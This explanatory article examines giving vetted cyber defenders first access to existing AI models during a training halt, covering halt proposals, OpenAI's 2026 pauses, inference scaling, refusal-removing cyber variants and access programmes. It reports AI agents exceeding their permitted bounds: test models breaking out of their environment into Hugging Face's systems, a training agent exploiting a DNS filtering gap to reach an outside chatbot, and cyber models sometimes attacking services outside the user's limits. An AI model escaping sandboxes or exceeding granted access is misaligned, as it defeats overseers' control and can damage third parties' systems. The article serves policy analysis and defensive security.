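# Defender-first access to existing AI models during a halt on AI training

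## What a training halt stops and what it leaves in use

Defender-first access is a proposed way to protect computer systems during a training halt, which is a voluntary or agreed stop on training AI models above a stated size or capability. Vetted security teams, maintainers of widely used software and operators of essential services such as power grids and hospitals would get the strongest existing models before the public does, or with fewer restrictions. People who call for a halt mostly fear that future systems will escape human control or give dangerous abilities to anyone who asks. By 2026, the leading models already had one such ability, since they could find unknown weaknesses in software and work out how to exploit them.

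Existing models stay in use during a training halt. Attackers and defenders can both keep using any models they can access, but neither gets the better model they were waiting for. The proposal aims to favour defenders by giving them access to the existing models first. Nobody has yet tried this under a general halt. The nearest evidence comes from access programmes that developers ran in 2026 while most training continued, and from two short pauses at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.

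### Training, further training and inference

A large AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions of them. Training sets these weights. In the main training run, thousands of specialised chips process a very large body of text, usually for weeks or months, adjusting the weights until the model predicts that text well. Developers then train the model further on smaller amounts of more targeted material. A common method is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training software shifts the weights toward whatever scored well. Through further training, models learn to use tools, complete long tasks and refuse dangerous requests. Developers would also use it to make a cyber-permissive variant, a version that refuses fewer security tasks or does them better.

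Inference means running a trained model to get output, without changing its weights. A chatbot uses inference to answer a question, and an agent (a model that runs in a loop with tools such as a web browser or a command line) uses it to search through a company's code overnight.

A halt could in principle stop all of this, but the main run is the easiest part to find and forbid because it needs so many expensive chips in one place. Inference runs on the same chips, so a rule that bans training but allows inference is harder to check than it sounds. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2026 Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposal by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, would have inspectors begin by determining whether chips are running existing AIs or training new ones. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant devices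 on the chips will one day show this, and they want inspectors to have continuous physical access until then.

Further training changes a model's weights, so it is training, but it can need far less computation than the main run, and a rule that counts only large runs could miss it. A rule could instead count all the computation ever used to train a model, but then any further training of a model already over the limit would break the rule at the first step. The choice matters to defenders because it determines whether anyone may still adapt models trained before the halt for security work.

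### One flaw, two users

A program that unpacks compressed files might read the unpacked length from the first bytes of each file and set aside that much memory. If the programmer forgot to check that the contents fit, an attacker can build a file that lists its unpacked length as 1,000 bytes but unpacks to 1,200. The last 200 bytes spill into neighbouring memory, where the program may keep the address of the next instruction it will run. With the right 200 bytes, the attacker can run their own code on the machine.

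The missing check is a vulnerability. The crafted file is an exploit, a working method of using the vulnerability, and the line of code that adds the check is a patch. Suppose someone gives the source code to a capable model and asks whether the function handles malformed files safely. A good answer points to the function, explains what is missing and supplies a file that crashes the program, which proves that the flaw is real. The maintainer wants all of this in order to write and test the patch, but an attacker can use the same answer as the first half of an exploit.

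The same output serves maintainers and attackers, and very often the same request produces it. Some requests do reveal bad intent. For example, nobody outside a hospital has an honest reason to ask for a way into that hospital's servers. But an ordinary question about a piece of code could come from either a maintainer or an attacker. If safeguards (the refusals, filters and monitoring that limit what users can get from a model) rely on the request alone, they must either turn the maintainer away or help the attacker. The whole case for vetting people as well as prompts is that knowing who is asking can help tell the two apart.

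A real flaw from 2026 had much the same consequence as the invented one. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI found it during an exercise in which AI agents attacked the company's own defences. The flaw was in Brotli, a compression tool used by popular web software such as Node.js, and an attacker could have exploited it to run code on affected systems by sending them malicious data. Brotli's maintainers had removed the root cause from the source code in February, before anyone knew that it created a vulnerability, but they released a new version and published a record of the flaw only after OpenAI told them about it. In the meantime, anyone else whose model could find the flaw could have used it against any system still running the old version.

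### What halt designs do with existing models

The best-known call for a halt is an open letter from March 2023, signed by more than 1,800 technologists and AI figures, including Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak. It asked all AI laboratories to pause for six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The request did not cover GPT-4 itself, which stayed on sale along with everything companies had built on it. One of these products was Microsoft's Security Copilot, a tool for defenders that VentureBeat described in its coverage of the letter that week. It used GPT-4 to turn alerts from security software into a readable account of an incident.

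Several security specialists opposed the letter anyway. Steve Grobman, the chief technology officer of the antivirus company McAfee, told VentureBeat that a pause would bind companies with ethics and standards while unscrupulous actors carried on. Jeff Pollard, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, thought it would "just cost cybersecurity teams in the long run" to pretend a pause would help.

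Grobman's point is weaker than it looks when applied to ordinary criminals. Few of them train large models. They use what companies sell or publish, so a pause at those companies also limits what criminals get next. The point applies more strongly to a well-funded state, or to a developer outside the pause that keeps releasing open-weight models, which anyone can download and run beyond the developer's control. Pollard mainly worried that security teams needed to start learning the technology, and they can do that on existing models. A pause deprives them of the next model. That was a modest loss in 2023, when the defensive product on show summarised alerts, but it is a much bigger one when the next model might find flaws that every earlier tool and human reviewer missed.

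Scher and colleagues propose something far stricter than the letter. Under an agreement led by the United States and China, a coalition would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations (FLOP), require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. To prevent anyone from hiding large runs, the agreement would also require any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a monitored facility.

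The cap is below the amount of computation used to train some open-weight models that people have already downloaded. By the estimates that Scher and colleagues use, DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, about four times the cap, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. Scher and colleagues also cite a trend in which the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a developer could match DeepSeek-R1 while staying under the cap about 15 months after its release. The agreement therefore also restricts research into better training methods, to break the trend. If that worked, newly trained general models would stay well behind the best existing ones for as long as the halt lasts, and defenders would depend on already-trained models for their strongest tools.

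Existing models stay in use under the agreement. Scher and colleagues want to preserve "access to current, safe AI applications", but they assumed that the halt would come before anyone had trained a dangerous system. If a model already exists that could do catastrophic harm through inference alone, they say, governments must control inference as well as training, and they admit that this would take more invasive measures than their framework contains.

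It is no longer obvious which side of that line the best models fall on. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI placed its model Astra at the "Critical" level of cyber capability, the first time it had given any model that rating. OpenAI said that Astra, given suitable tools and access, could find new flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without human direction. That may fall short of catastrophe, but negotiators writing a halt after Astra could hardly assume that inference is harmless.

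Other designs would freeze capability directly and treat limits on computation as one of several tools. The simplest version holds each company at the level it has reached, while a looser one lets the others catch up with the leader but go no further. Both keep existing models running. The ceiling can also be based on "breakout time", a term borrowed from nuclear arms control, which here means the time a rule-breaker would need to get from the permitted models to dangerous ones. Since strong models speed up AI research, this time may be too short even with today's models, and the consistent response would then be to delete the weights of the strongest. Defenders would lose those models too. Deletion also wouldn't remove open-weight models or copies that have already been stolen, so in the worst case only thieves would still have a banned model.

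### OpenAI's pauses of August and September 2026

No state has put any of these designs into force. The closest real cases are two pauses that OpenAI imposed on itself. In both, the company stopped some training and some inference but kept its products running.

OpenAI described the first halt on August 18, 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks, the company stopped RL training on its latest models intended for release. It did so because, in July, OpenAI models being tested had broken out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and, separately, because early evidence suggested that Astra might reach the Critical level. OpenAI's largest planned RL run was still on hold when the post appeared, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued.

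Some inference stopped as well. Right after the July incident, OpenAI paused its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet, then let workloads resume one at a time. The strictest conditions applied to work involving Astra or cyber models, including research that might have produced a model better at finding flaws. Many of those workloads were still paused on August 18. OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work to the new, more secure environments first, and did not say in the post that defensive cyber work would also get priority.

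Outside the laboratory little changed. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that work on customer-facing products continued.

The second pause followed an incident on September 20. An agent in a training run was supposed to identify a person from clues in a blog post without access to the live internet. It found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates web names into numerical addresses, and used it to question an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run. As quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), it "subsequently decided to pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. The company added that it would never resume training the model involved.

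Press accounts give different dates. The agency story in NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* puts the incident on September 2. OpenAI published its own chronology on October 23 in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. According to the passages quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, RL training and internal inference resumed on October 1, 11 days after the pause began. That means the pause began on September 20, which is also the date of the incident in OpenAI's earlier report. The wider pause came "subsequently", so some of the work probably stopped for a little less than 11 days.

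Customers kept their access this time as well. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), which the Beijing news site 千龙网 republished from the newspaper Beijing Business Today, states that the pause applied only to internal development. It adds that ChatGPT and the public API, through which other companies' software calls OpenAI's models, ran as usual. The article does not attribute this to OpenAI, but the claim is consistent with the company's later phrase "internal inference". It is also consistent with *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026), in the Brazilian magazine Exame, which notes that the security changes affected research environments different from the ones customers use.

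The evidence on whether vetted defenders kept their access is indirect. None of these accounts states whether a trusted-access programme (a developer's scheme for verifying defenders and giving them a capable model) shut down or stayed open during either pause. OpenAI's ordinary services kept running, so defenders who used released models through them very probably kept their access. This is less certain for anyone with early access to an unreleased model, because such a model falls between research and product.

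The wording of the September pause shows how easily a halt could cut off defenders. Security work is almost by definition inference with tools, because the agent reads code, runs it, sends it bad input and watches what breaks. If OpenAI had applied its sentence about "inference with tool-use" to customers, it would have cut off defenders but still let people chat. A government could do the same by accident if it copied that sentence into a general halt.

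Some defensive work also took place during the September pause. OpenAI had made more red-teaming, meaning deliberate attacks on its own systems to find weak points, a condition for restarting. It used teams of AI agents, and according to The Tribune these found previously unknown vulnerabilities in open-source components, which OpenAI reported to the maintainers and vendors. The Brotli flaw was found in this exercise. Some tool-using inference must therefore have continued while the rest was paused, and existing models produced new and useful findings while frontier training was halted. But OpenAI had advantages that an outside defender with an ordinary account lacks. It owned both the models and most of the systems under attack, and, according to Exame, researchers gave the agents code and hints to guide the search.

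Neither pause shows much about the drawbacks of a long halt. They lasted two weeks and 11 days, less than the usual gap between model releases, and OpenAI's competitors did not have to stop. A defender who wanted a better model could look for one from a competitor or wait.

### The problem and the proposed remedy

OpenAI describes Astra as able both to find unknown flaws, which is defenders' daily work, and to develop ways to exploit them. If evidence that a model can develop exploits sets off a halt, as it helped to do in August, the halt also holds back the models that would have been best at finding flaws. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, names GPT‑6.1 Astra as a model the company held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Defenders cannot use that model to scan their code while it remains unreleased.

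A halt also keeps attackers from using the stronger models that would have been trained, which is the best argument that it might help defence on balance. Existing models can find only a finite number of flaws in any given piece of software, and a halt gives maintainers time to work through them before a stronger model finds more. But the argument holds only if everyone observes the halt, including developers who would publish their weights, and if defenders use the time.

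Scher and colleagues argue that there will probably be a period when AI can carry out attacks but has not yet hardened critical computer systems against them, even if hardening all of those systems is eventually possible. This is their reply to the suggestion that society could build defences and adapt, and they offer it as a reason to stop early. If the halt comes after the attacking models exist, training stops during that period, and defenders have to harden the systems with the models already available.

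Defender-first access is a proposal to change who can use existing models and on what terms, without improving the models themselves. Vetted defenders would search their own software for flaws with the strongest models already trained, while the public, including attackers, would have weaker models or the same ones under tighter safeguards. The head start is the time between defenders' access to a capability and attackers' access to an equivalent one. The measure's success depends on whether defenders can get fixes installed in that time.

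No halt proposal described here includes defender-first access to existing models. The 2023 letter had no clause on it, and neither does the main text of the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted. They list empowering defensive actors early as a rival approach to AI risk, alongside licensing and a joint global project, and argue that only preventing superintelligence is sufficient. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October 2026, comes closer to combining defender access with a halt. OpenAI describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may favour defence, and proposes ways to get advanced models to defenders before offensive capabilities spread. In the same list, it includes "pacing the frontier", its term for collective limits on the speed of development, as a separate strand and promises concrete proposals later. It does not make either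 policy a condition of the other.

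## What a model can still do for defenders when its training has stopped

Once training stops, a model's weights no longer change, but defenders can still get more out of the model by letting it work longer on each task, giving it source code and test machines, building better software around it, and removing some of the filters between it and the user. To make a cyber-permissive variant, however, a developer has to change the weights. If a halt also barred further training of existing models, defenders would keep the variants that existed when the halt began but get no new ones.

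### Longer runs on the same weights

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and evaluators usually cap the number an agent may use on one task. A security agent uses tokens as it reads code, runs commands and recovers from mistakes. With a higher cap, it can keep working, or abandon a bad start and try again.

In March 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, published *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which measures how much a higher token cap helps. In the tests, done with the security company Irregular, models could use up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the cap rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. Success grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points.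 Going from 25 million tokens to 50 million helps about as much as going from one million to two, but uses 25 times as many extra tokens. Even at the 50-million cap, an average run cost only around $10, and no run reached $60.

A later post, AISI's *More compute, more capability*, expresses the gain as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. Increasing the budget from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million raised one recent model's horizon from around 40 minutes to around four hours, and raised the best models' horizon from roughly two hours to 14. Each model's weights were the same at both budgets, so the whole gain came from inference.

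AISI estimated in February 2026 that the horizon of the best models doubled every 4.7 months with a fixed budget of 2.5 million tokens. At that pace, it would take a little over a year of progress in training to match the sixfold or sevenfold gain on these tasks that came from a budget 20 times larger.

Defenders under a halt could not count on getting all of that gain. AISI chose the 2.5-million-token cap to keep results comparable over time, and it is low by current standards, so a team that already runs agents overnight has had much of the gain. The 14-hour figure is also shaky. As of May, the longest task in the suite took a human 12 hours, so unless AISI has added longer ones since, the estimate extends past anything it tested. Repeating the gain also gets expensive. According to AISI, an agent uses millions of tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, and billions on a week's work.

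The later a halt begins, the more defenders can gain from extra computation, because newer models make better use of it than older ones. Older models are still worth keeping. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the suite, so a team that runs several frozen models over the same code may find flaws that the newest one would miss.

Extra computation helps most when the agent can check its own work. On a set of health questions, where checking was hard, the performance of every model AISI tested levelled off within its usual budget. Looking for flaws suits long runs because the agent can test whether an exploit works. Other defensive work, such as judging whether an odd login is an intrusion, is much harder for the agent to check, and AISI's cyber results may not carry over to it.

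### The simulated network attacks

AISI also runs models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack in many steps. One range, "The Last Ones", copies a corporate network and requires a 32-step attack, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. No model completed the attack on a budget below 30 million tokens.

The first to do so was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given to selected partners but withheld from the public. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it finished three of ten runs and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model. Mythos Preview's performance was still improving when its runs reached the 100-million-token limit, again showing that a model with fixed weights does better with a larger token budget.

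In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that Mythos Preview completed six of ten runs, and that it also completed three of ten runs of "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial equipment that it had previously failed. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in three of ten runs.

The rise from three runs to six came with a newer checkpoint, a later snapshot of the weights, although the model's name had not changed. AISI credits the stronger results to that checkpoint. A halt that stopped all work on the weights would have prevented this improvement. Ten runs is a small sample, however. If the two checkpoints had been equally good, chance alone would produce a gap that large about a quarter of the time. On the same range, OpenAI reports two successful runs in ten for GPT-5.5, where AISI found three, and seven in ten for the next model,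 GPT-5.6 Sol. The success on "Cooling Tower" is better evidence that the newer checkpoint was stronger.

Security teams can use the same skill to test their own networks. But the ranges had no staff watching for intruders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the results are weak evidence of how well a model would help defend a live network.

### Source code, test machines and surrounding software

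A harness is the software that runs a model as an agent. It divides up the work, supplies tools, stores notes and checks results. Engineers can keep improving it throughout a halt.

OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel in October 2026 shows how much a harness can do. The kernel, which has more than 40 million lines of code, is the core of the operating system behind Android phones and most cloud servers. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026), a first group of agents picked out the parts that matter for security and that an ordinary user can reach, about 7% of the code. A second group read those parts and reported 2,308 possible flaws within 12 hours. Other agents tried to trigger each flaw on isolated virtual machines and reproduced 1,724 of them. Finally, agents tried to turn the most promising ones into exploits that give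 an ordinary user full control of the machine. After merging duplicates, OpenAI counted 948 distinct flaws with working exploits.

A person using the same model through a chat window could not have done this in weeks. The harness also corrected the model's errors. In an early run, the agents claimed 200 successful exploits, but human reviewers found that 20 used a different flaw from the one assigned. OpenAI tightened the instructions and added an independent check, neither of which required training.

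Anthropic offers similar tools for models that are already public. According to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's update on its programme for giving Mythos Preview to partners, qualifying customers can get a harness that maps a codebase and sorts the findings, a tool that identifies the parts an attacker would target, and the written instructions that Anthropic and its partners use. Anthropic says that many public models already find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones. It gives no figures for the same model with and without the tools, so it is unknown how much the tools help.

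Access to source code and test machines favours defenders when the software is private. A bank can give the model the bank's code and a copy of its servers to attack, while an outsider has to guess how they work. With open-source software such as Linux, the attacker has the same code and can build the same test machine.

Test systems are harder to come by for physical equipment. Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems, tested an OpenAI cyber model on a mock power plant and gave it almost no information. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that the model distinguished the industrial equipment from the office computers, then found two unknown flaws in software that manages data for protective relays, the devices that cut power when something goes wrong. Nobody could responsibly run that search on a working plant,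 so building more test systems like this one would be one of the surer ways to get more out of existing models during a halt.

### Refusals inside and outside the model

Developers block dangerous requests in two ways. Filters outside the model screen its inputs and outputs, and a developer can quickly switch them off for a trusted user. Developers also train the model to refuse some requests, and that behavior is stored in its weights.

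*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) reports the effects of removing filters and of further training separately. Daybreak, OpenAI's trusted-access programme, has a Blue tier that gives approved users OpenAI's general models without the external filters, and a Red tier that gives them models OpenAI has trained further for security work. On a set of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining exploits, GPT-5.6 Sol with all its filters complied 1.5% of the time. Removing the filters raised this to 2.0%. The further-trained GPT-5.5-Cyber complied with 57.3% of the requests, and its successor GPT-5.6-Cyber with 95.0%.

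Looser access rules therefore had almost no effect on requests of this kind until OpenAI changed the weights. One of OpenAI's example requests is for a complete tool that bypasses a Mac's password store and decrypts the browser's cookies. Of the models OpenAI compared, only GPT-5.6-Cyber supplied the tool.

OpenAI built this test from requests that its ordinary models were likely to refuse, so the figures do not mean that Blue access is useless. OpenAI recommends Blue access to most defenders for jobs such as reviewing code, analysing malware and checking patches. A halt on training would mainly hurt those who need to write exploits, including testers who break into systems with the owner's permission and researchers who have to prove that a flaw is serious. A developer that had saved a copy of the weights from before refusal training could offer that copy to them, but it would also lack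 any useful skills the model learned later.

A model that complies with a request may also still do it poorly. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than Sol on ExploitGym, which tests turning known flaws into exploits. It did worse on a test of finding flaws and writing them up, which OpenAI attributes to shorter, less detailed reports. It also trailed Sol on a harder exploit test with a limit of 300 turns, though the gap narrowed when OpenAI allowed 600. OpenAI notes that the cyber model tends to use more tokens, so some of its lead on other tests may come from extra inference. A Sol user with a larger budget might have reduced that lead.

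ChatAI's *OpenAI Unveils GPT-5.5-Cyber Amid Growing AI Cybersecurity Race* reported that OpenAI had trained the first version of GPT-5.5-Cyber to be more permissive than GPT-5.5 and did not expect it to do much better on benchmarks. An update then improved its skill too. According to CyberMaterial, the updated model reproduced 85.6% of the known flaws in the CyberGym benchmark, up from 81.8% for the first version.

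### GPT-6 Cyber

On November 5, 2026, OpenAI announced a variant of Astra in a post titled *GPT‑6 Cyber*. In the post, as quoted by The Vanguard USA, OpenAI claims that the variant outperforms Astra on most cyber tasks, "even when Astra does not refuse the request". If so, a defender with unrestricted access to Astra would still lack some capability that only further training provides.

The published figures support the claim, though they are all OpenAI's own. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber found 40.3% of the flaws on a test of breaking into websites, about a quarter more than Astra's 32%. On a benchmark of remote exploits, GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks, but Astra with Blue access refused all of them, so the comparison doesn't show how well Astra could have done.

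The Linux results don't separate the effect of a newer base model from that of further security training, because GPT-6 Cyber has both. It produced exploits for 948 flaws, against 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol with the same harness. OpenAI also spent more on the GPT-6 Cyber run, which cost $1,213,430 in October. Enter.co's *OpenAI: su IA encontró 948 exploits de privilegios en Linux* (2026) puts the cost of the Sol run, in July, at $513,690. Per dollar, GPT-6 Cyber exploited about 2.4 times as many flaws, which is a large gain but well below the more than fivefold increase in the total.

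The newer base model probably accounts for much of the improvement. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a study by Irregular with OpenAI, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real systems without the extra cyber training, while Sol had solved 34. Defenders would lose gains of this kind under any halt on large training runs. They might also lose the smaller gain from Astra to GPT-6 Cyber, depending on how the halt treats further training of existing models.

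OpenAI began releasing Astra in early September, two months before it announced the cyber variant. If a halt on all training had begun in mid-September, defenders would have had to choose between Astra, which refused much of the advanced work, and GPT-5.6-Cyber, which would do that work but was less capable. GPT-5.6-Cyber scored 32.1% on ExploitGym, and GPT-6 Cyber later scored 48.5%.

They would also have missed an improvement in safety. OpenAI tested whether its cyber models would attack a tempting service outside the user's limits. Without special instructions, GPT-5.6-Cyber stayed within the limits in 94.49% of tests, straying about once in 18. GPT-6 Cyber strayed about once in 1,400. The Vanguard USA reports that GPT-6 Cyber's training included a simulation of the Hugging Face incident. A security team that leaves an agent running overnight has good reason to want that training, and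 a halt on all changes to the weights would forbid it.

There is still a strong case for forbidding the training of defensive variants during a halt. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber as Critical, and the training that makes a variant better for defenders also makes it more dangerous if it leaks. An exemption for defensive variants would let developers keep improving the ability that may have prompted the halt.

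### Firefox at three dates

AI models from three stages of 2026 searched Mozilla's web browser Firefox for flaws, and each later model found some that remained. These results give a rough idea of what defenders would have lost if training had stopped at different times that year.

| Model | Firefox version | Reported flaws | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 148 | Fewer than about 27 | Flaws found with the model, worked out from Anthropic's statement that the Mythos figure was over ten times higher |
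| Claude Mythos Preview | 150 | 271 | Flaws that Mozilla found and fixed while testing the model |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Many fixes in 159 | 81 | Previously unknown flaws that Mozilla rated high-severity |

If these counts are taken at face value, a halt after Opus 4.6 would have left most of the 271 flaws in place, and a halt after Mythos Preview would have left the 81. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Firefox, says GPT-6 Cyber found new serious flaws "even after further hardening with multiple generations of frontier models". He works for neither developer, so his statement is stronger evidence than their claims.

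These counts are not a reliable comparison of the three models, however. Anthropic's post gives the first two without severity ratings, while the third includes only serious flaws. ETV Bharat adds that GPT-6 Cyber also showed 30 known Firefox issues to be worse than people had thought, but these are not included in the 81. The reports also don't give the number of tokens or staff hours used in each search. Mythos Preview may have found more flaws than Opus partly because more effort went into its search.

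The code also changed, so some of the 81 flaws may be in features that Mozilla added after the Mythos search, and Mythos Preview could not have found those. That would make GPT-6 Cyber look better than it is. Earlier searches had the opposite effect, because they removed the easier flaws and left the harder ones. The published counts don't show which effect was larger.

A fair test would give all three models the same old version of Firefox and the same budget, though the newest model might have seen the published fixes during training. Without such a test, the Firefox results show at most that new models released over a year kept finding serious flaws in a heavily examined program. They don't show how many of those flaws a frozen model would have found with more time.

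### Why repeated scans find less

Suppose a program contains 100 flaws and a model scans it again and again. Each flaw has some chance p of turning up in one scan. The chance that it first turns up in scan number k is p(1 − p)^(k−1), because the model must miss it in every earlier scan. If 50 of the flaws are easy, with a 50% chance each, and 50 are hard, with a 2% chance each, the first scan finds 26 on average. The second finds about 13 new ones, the fifth between two and three, and the tenth fewer than one. After ten scans, the model has found about 59 of the 100 flaws, and almost all of the rest are hard.

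If each later release adds new code with ten flaws in the same proportions, and the team scans once per release, each scan finds about six flaws at first. The easy flaws disappear almost as fast as programmers add them, but the hard ones accumulate, at first by about four per release. As their number grows, each scan catches a few more of them, so the total found per scan rises slowly towards ten over a hundred releases or more. By then the code contains well over 200 hard flaws, unless someone improves the harness, pays for many more scans or trains a better model. During a halt that everyone obeyed, those flaws would be hard for attackers to find too. If training resumed and the public got the new model immediately, the flaws would become easier for attackers and defenders to find at about the same time.

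OpenAI designed its security agent Aardvark around this pattern. *Introducing Aardvark* says the agent searches a project's history when a team first connects it, then inspects each new change. Under a halt, searching the history would take less work over time, but inspecting new changes would continue for as long as people write software. The investment firm Pebblebed studied how flaws enter the Linux kernel and concluded that more code means more bugs. Intel's programmers, for instance, contributed 8.4% of the changes and about 11% of the bugs. Differences in the kind of code may explain the gap, but the two shares are close enough to suggest that flaws increase roughly in proportion to new work.

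Some signs suggest that searchers are starting to work through the same pool of flaws. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that 588 of the 948 Linux flaws OpenAI exploited were previously unknown. The 360 others match the number that OpenAI listed, ten days after the scan began, as already fixed in the main code (61) or under public discussion (299). If every flaw were equally easy to find and the searchers worked independently, this overlap would mean that others had already found about 38% of all the flaws the model could find. The true share is probably lower, because different searchers tend to find the same easy flaws first.

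In his November 8 kernel update, Linux creator Linus Torvalds wrote that fixes were coming in faster than new reports, which "sounds lovely if true", according to ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel*. This may be a turning point, but it could also reflect one good week, or faster patching with no drop in discoveries.

Across all software, there was no such decline in the first eight months of 2026. Monthly disclosures of new flaws rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, according to Google figures reported by Enter.co. But developers kept releasing better models during those months and more people were using them, so the rise does not show what would happen if the models stayed the same. Finding out would require running one frozen model over the same code for months and counting the new flaws found in each pass.

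## How defenders are chosen, vetted and given access

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each decided who could use their strongest models for security work, and both began mainly with large organisations. Anthropic gave about 50 partners access to the first version of Mythos in April. By October, volunteers who maintained free software could apply to use its successors.

### The differential access framework

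A method for choosing defenders existed before these programmes did. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, recall that they coined the term "differential access" in a report of May 2025. It means shaping access to AI with advanced cyber capabilities so that defenders gain an advantage over attackers. In the 2025 framework, Ee and colleagues objected that developers often looked only at the harm a capability could do, without asking which defenders could use it safely. They proposed six steps:

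1. Measure the model's cyber capabilities, including what others could add with better tools or further training.
2. Set a specific goal, such as removing flaws from widely used open-source libraries.
3. Assess the defenders who could help reach that goal, and select some of them.
4. Decide how open access should be.
5. Plan the policies and support that defenders will need.
6. Build the technical controls, such as identity checks, filters and monitoring.

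For the first step, Ee and colleagues suggest using a scale from AISI that runs from 0 (no skill) to 6 (the skill of a well-resourced state). A model can be much better at some tasks than at others, so they would rate it by its highest score in any area.

The fourth step offers three approaches. Under "promote access", which suits low-risk capabilities, the developer makes the model widely available, encourages defenders to adopt it, and may publish the weights. Under "manage access", the developer checks who users are and gives more freedom to those it trusts. Under "deny by default", which is for models that could give a criminal group the abilities of a state, the developer turns almost everyone away but still looks for a way to help defenders.

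How much access a defender gets depends on its criticality and its maturity. Criticality is how much other people depend on the organisation, because their software relies on it or because it runs an essential service. Maturity is how well it protects its own systems and how readily its staff could use an AI tool. Ee and colleagues would prioritise "keystone defenders", such as Microsoft and the big cloud companies, which score high on both. In their sample scheme, keystone defenders get the full model with minimal safeguards. Smaller security firms and researchers get help with proof-of-concept exploits, which show that a flaw is real, but no detailed plans for attacking a particular target. Everyone else gets the ordinary restricted model.

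Many power and water companies provide critical services but lack the trained staff to get much from the model, and an attacker might steal their login. Ee and colleagues still put them in the top priority group, but would help many of them through the suppliers that build and monitor their systems. Independent researchers have the skills to use the model well, but few services would fail without them. They are also numerous and hard to oversee, so Ee and colleagues expect them to be among the first to lose access if a new model turns out to be much more dangerous.

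In the first of four example schemes, developers and governments give many security companies early access, funding and test equipment to build products for sectors such as energy. The second gives vetted researchers access to exploit-writing abilities that filters block for everyone else. The third is a "rapid response force", a small group of keystone defenders who search their own software for flaws before releasing it.

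In the last scheme, adversarial testing as a service, defenders never get access to the model. Its owner, a company or a government, uses it to attack a defender's systems as a hostile state would, then reports the weak points to the defender. The owner can also warn a software maker when the model finds a flaw in its product. Few people would have access to the model, so there would be few accounts to steal. But the tester may need access to the most sensitive systems of a bank or a grid operator. If an intelligence agency runs the service, customers may fear that it will use what it learns for its own attacks. If a company runs it, the price may keep out the organisations that most need it.

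All four schemes could run on already-trained models. A related idea is to give defenders a narrower model that has lost its knowledge of, say, biology. This would mostly have to be done before a halt, because all the methods that Ee and colleagues list for making such a model, apart from filters, involve training.

### The programmes of 2026

Project Glasswing closely resembles the rapid response force. Ee and Kraprayoon point out that Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, which they had named in 2025 as possible members of such a force, all became Glasswing partners. At the launch in April, Nolan (2026) described the first group in Fortune as Big Tech and cybersecurity firms. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It estimated that, for most partners,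 a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a test of criticality, and Anthropic also tested maturity by making each new member meet its security requirements before getting the model.

OpenAI had already opened a broader scheme in February, which it described in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). Its later programme, Daybreak, gained the Blue and Red tiers in August, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*.

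Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which is open to applications, at first had one level of access and covered only the Opus and Sonnet models. On October 6, Anthropic divided the program into three tiers and added Mythos to all of them (Anthropic, *Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). It is moving Glasswing members into the highest tier. On October 8, Anthropic introduced a programme for companies that protect essential services (Sabin, *Anthropic's new plan to protect critical infrastructure*, Axios, 2026).

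| Programme | Who qualifies | Model | Identity checks | Monitoring | Safeguards lifted |
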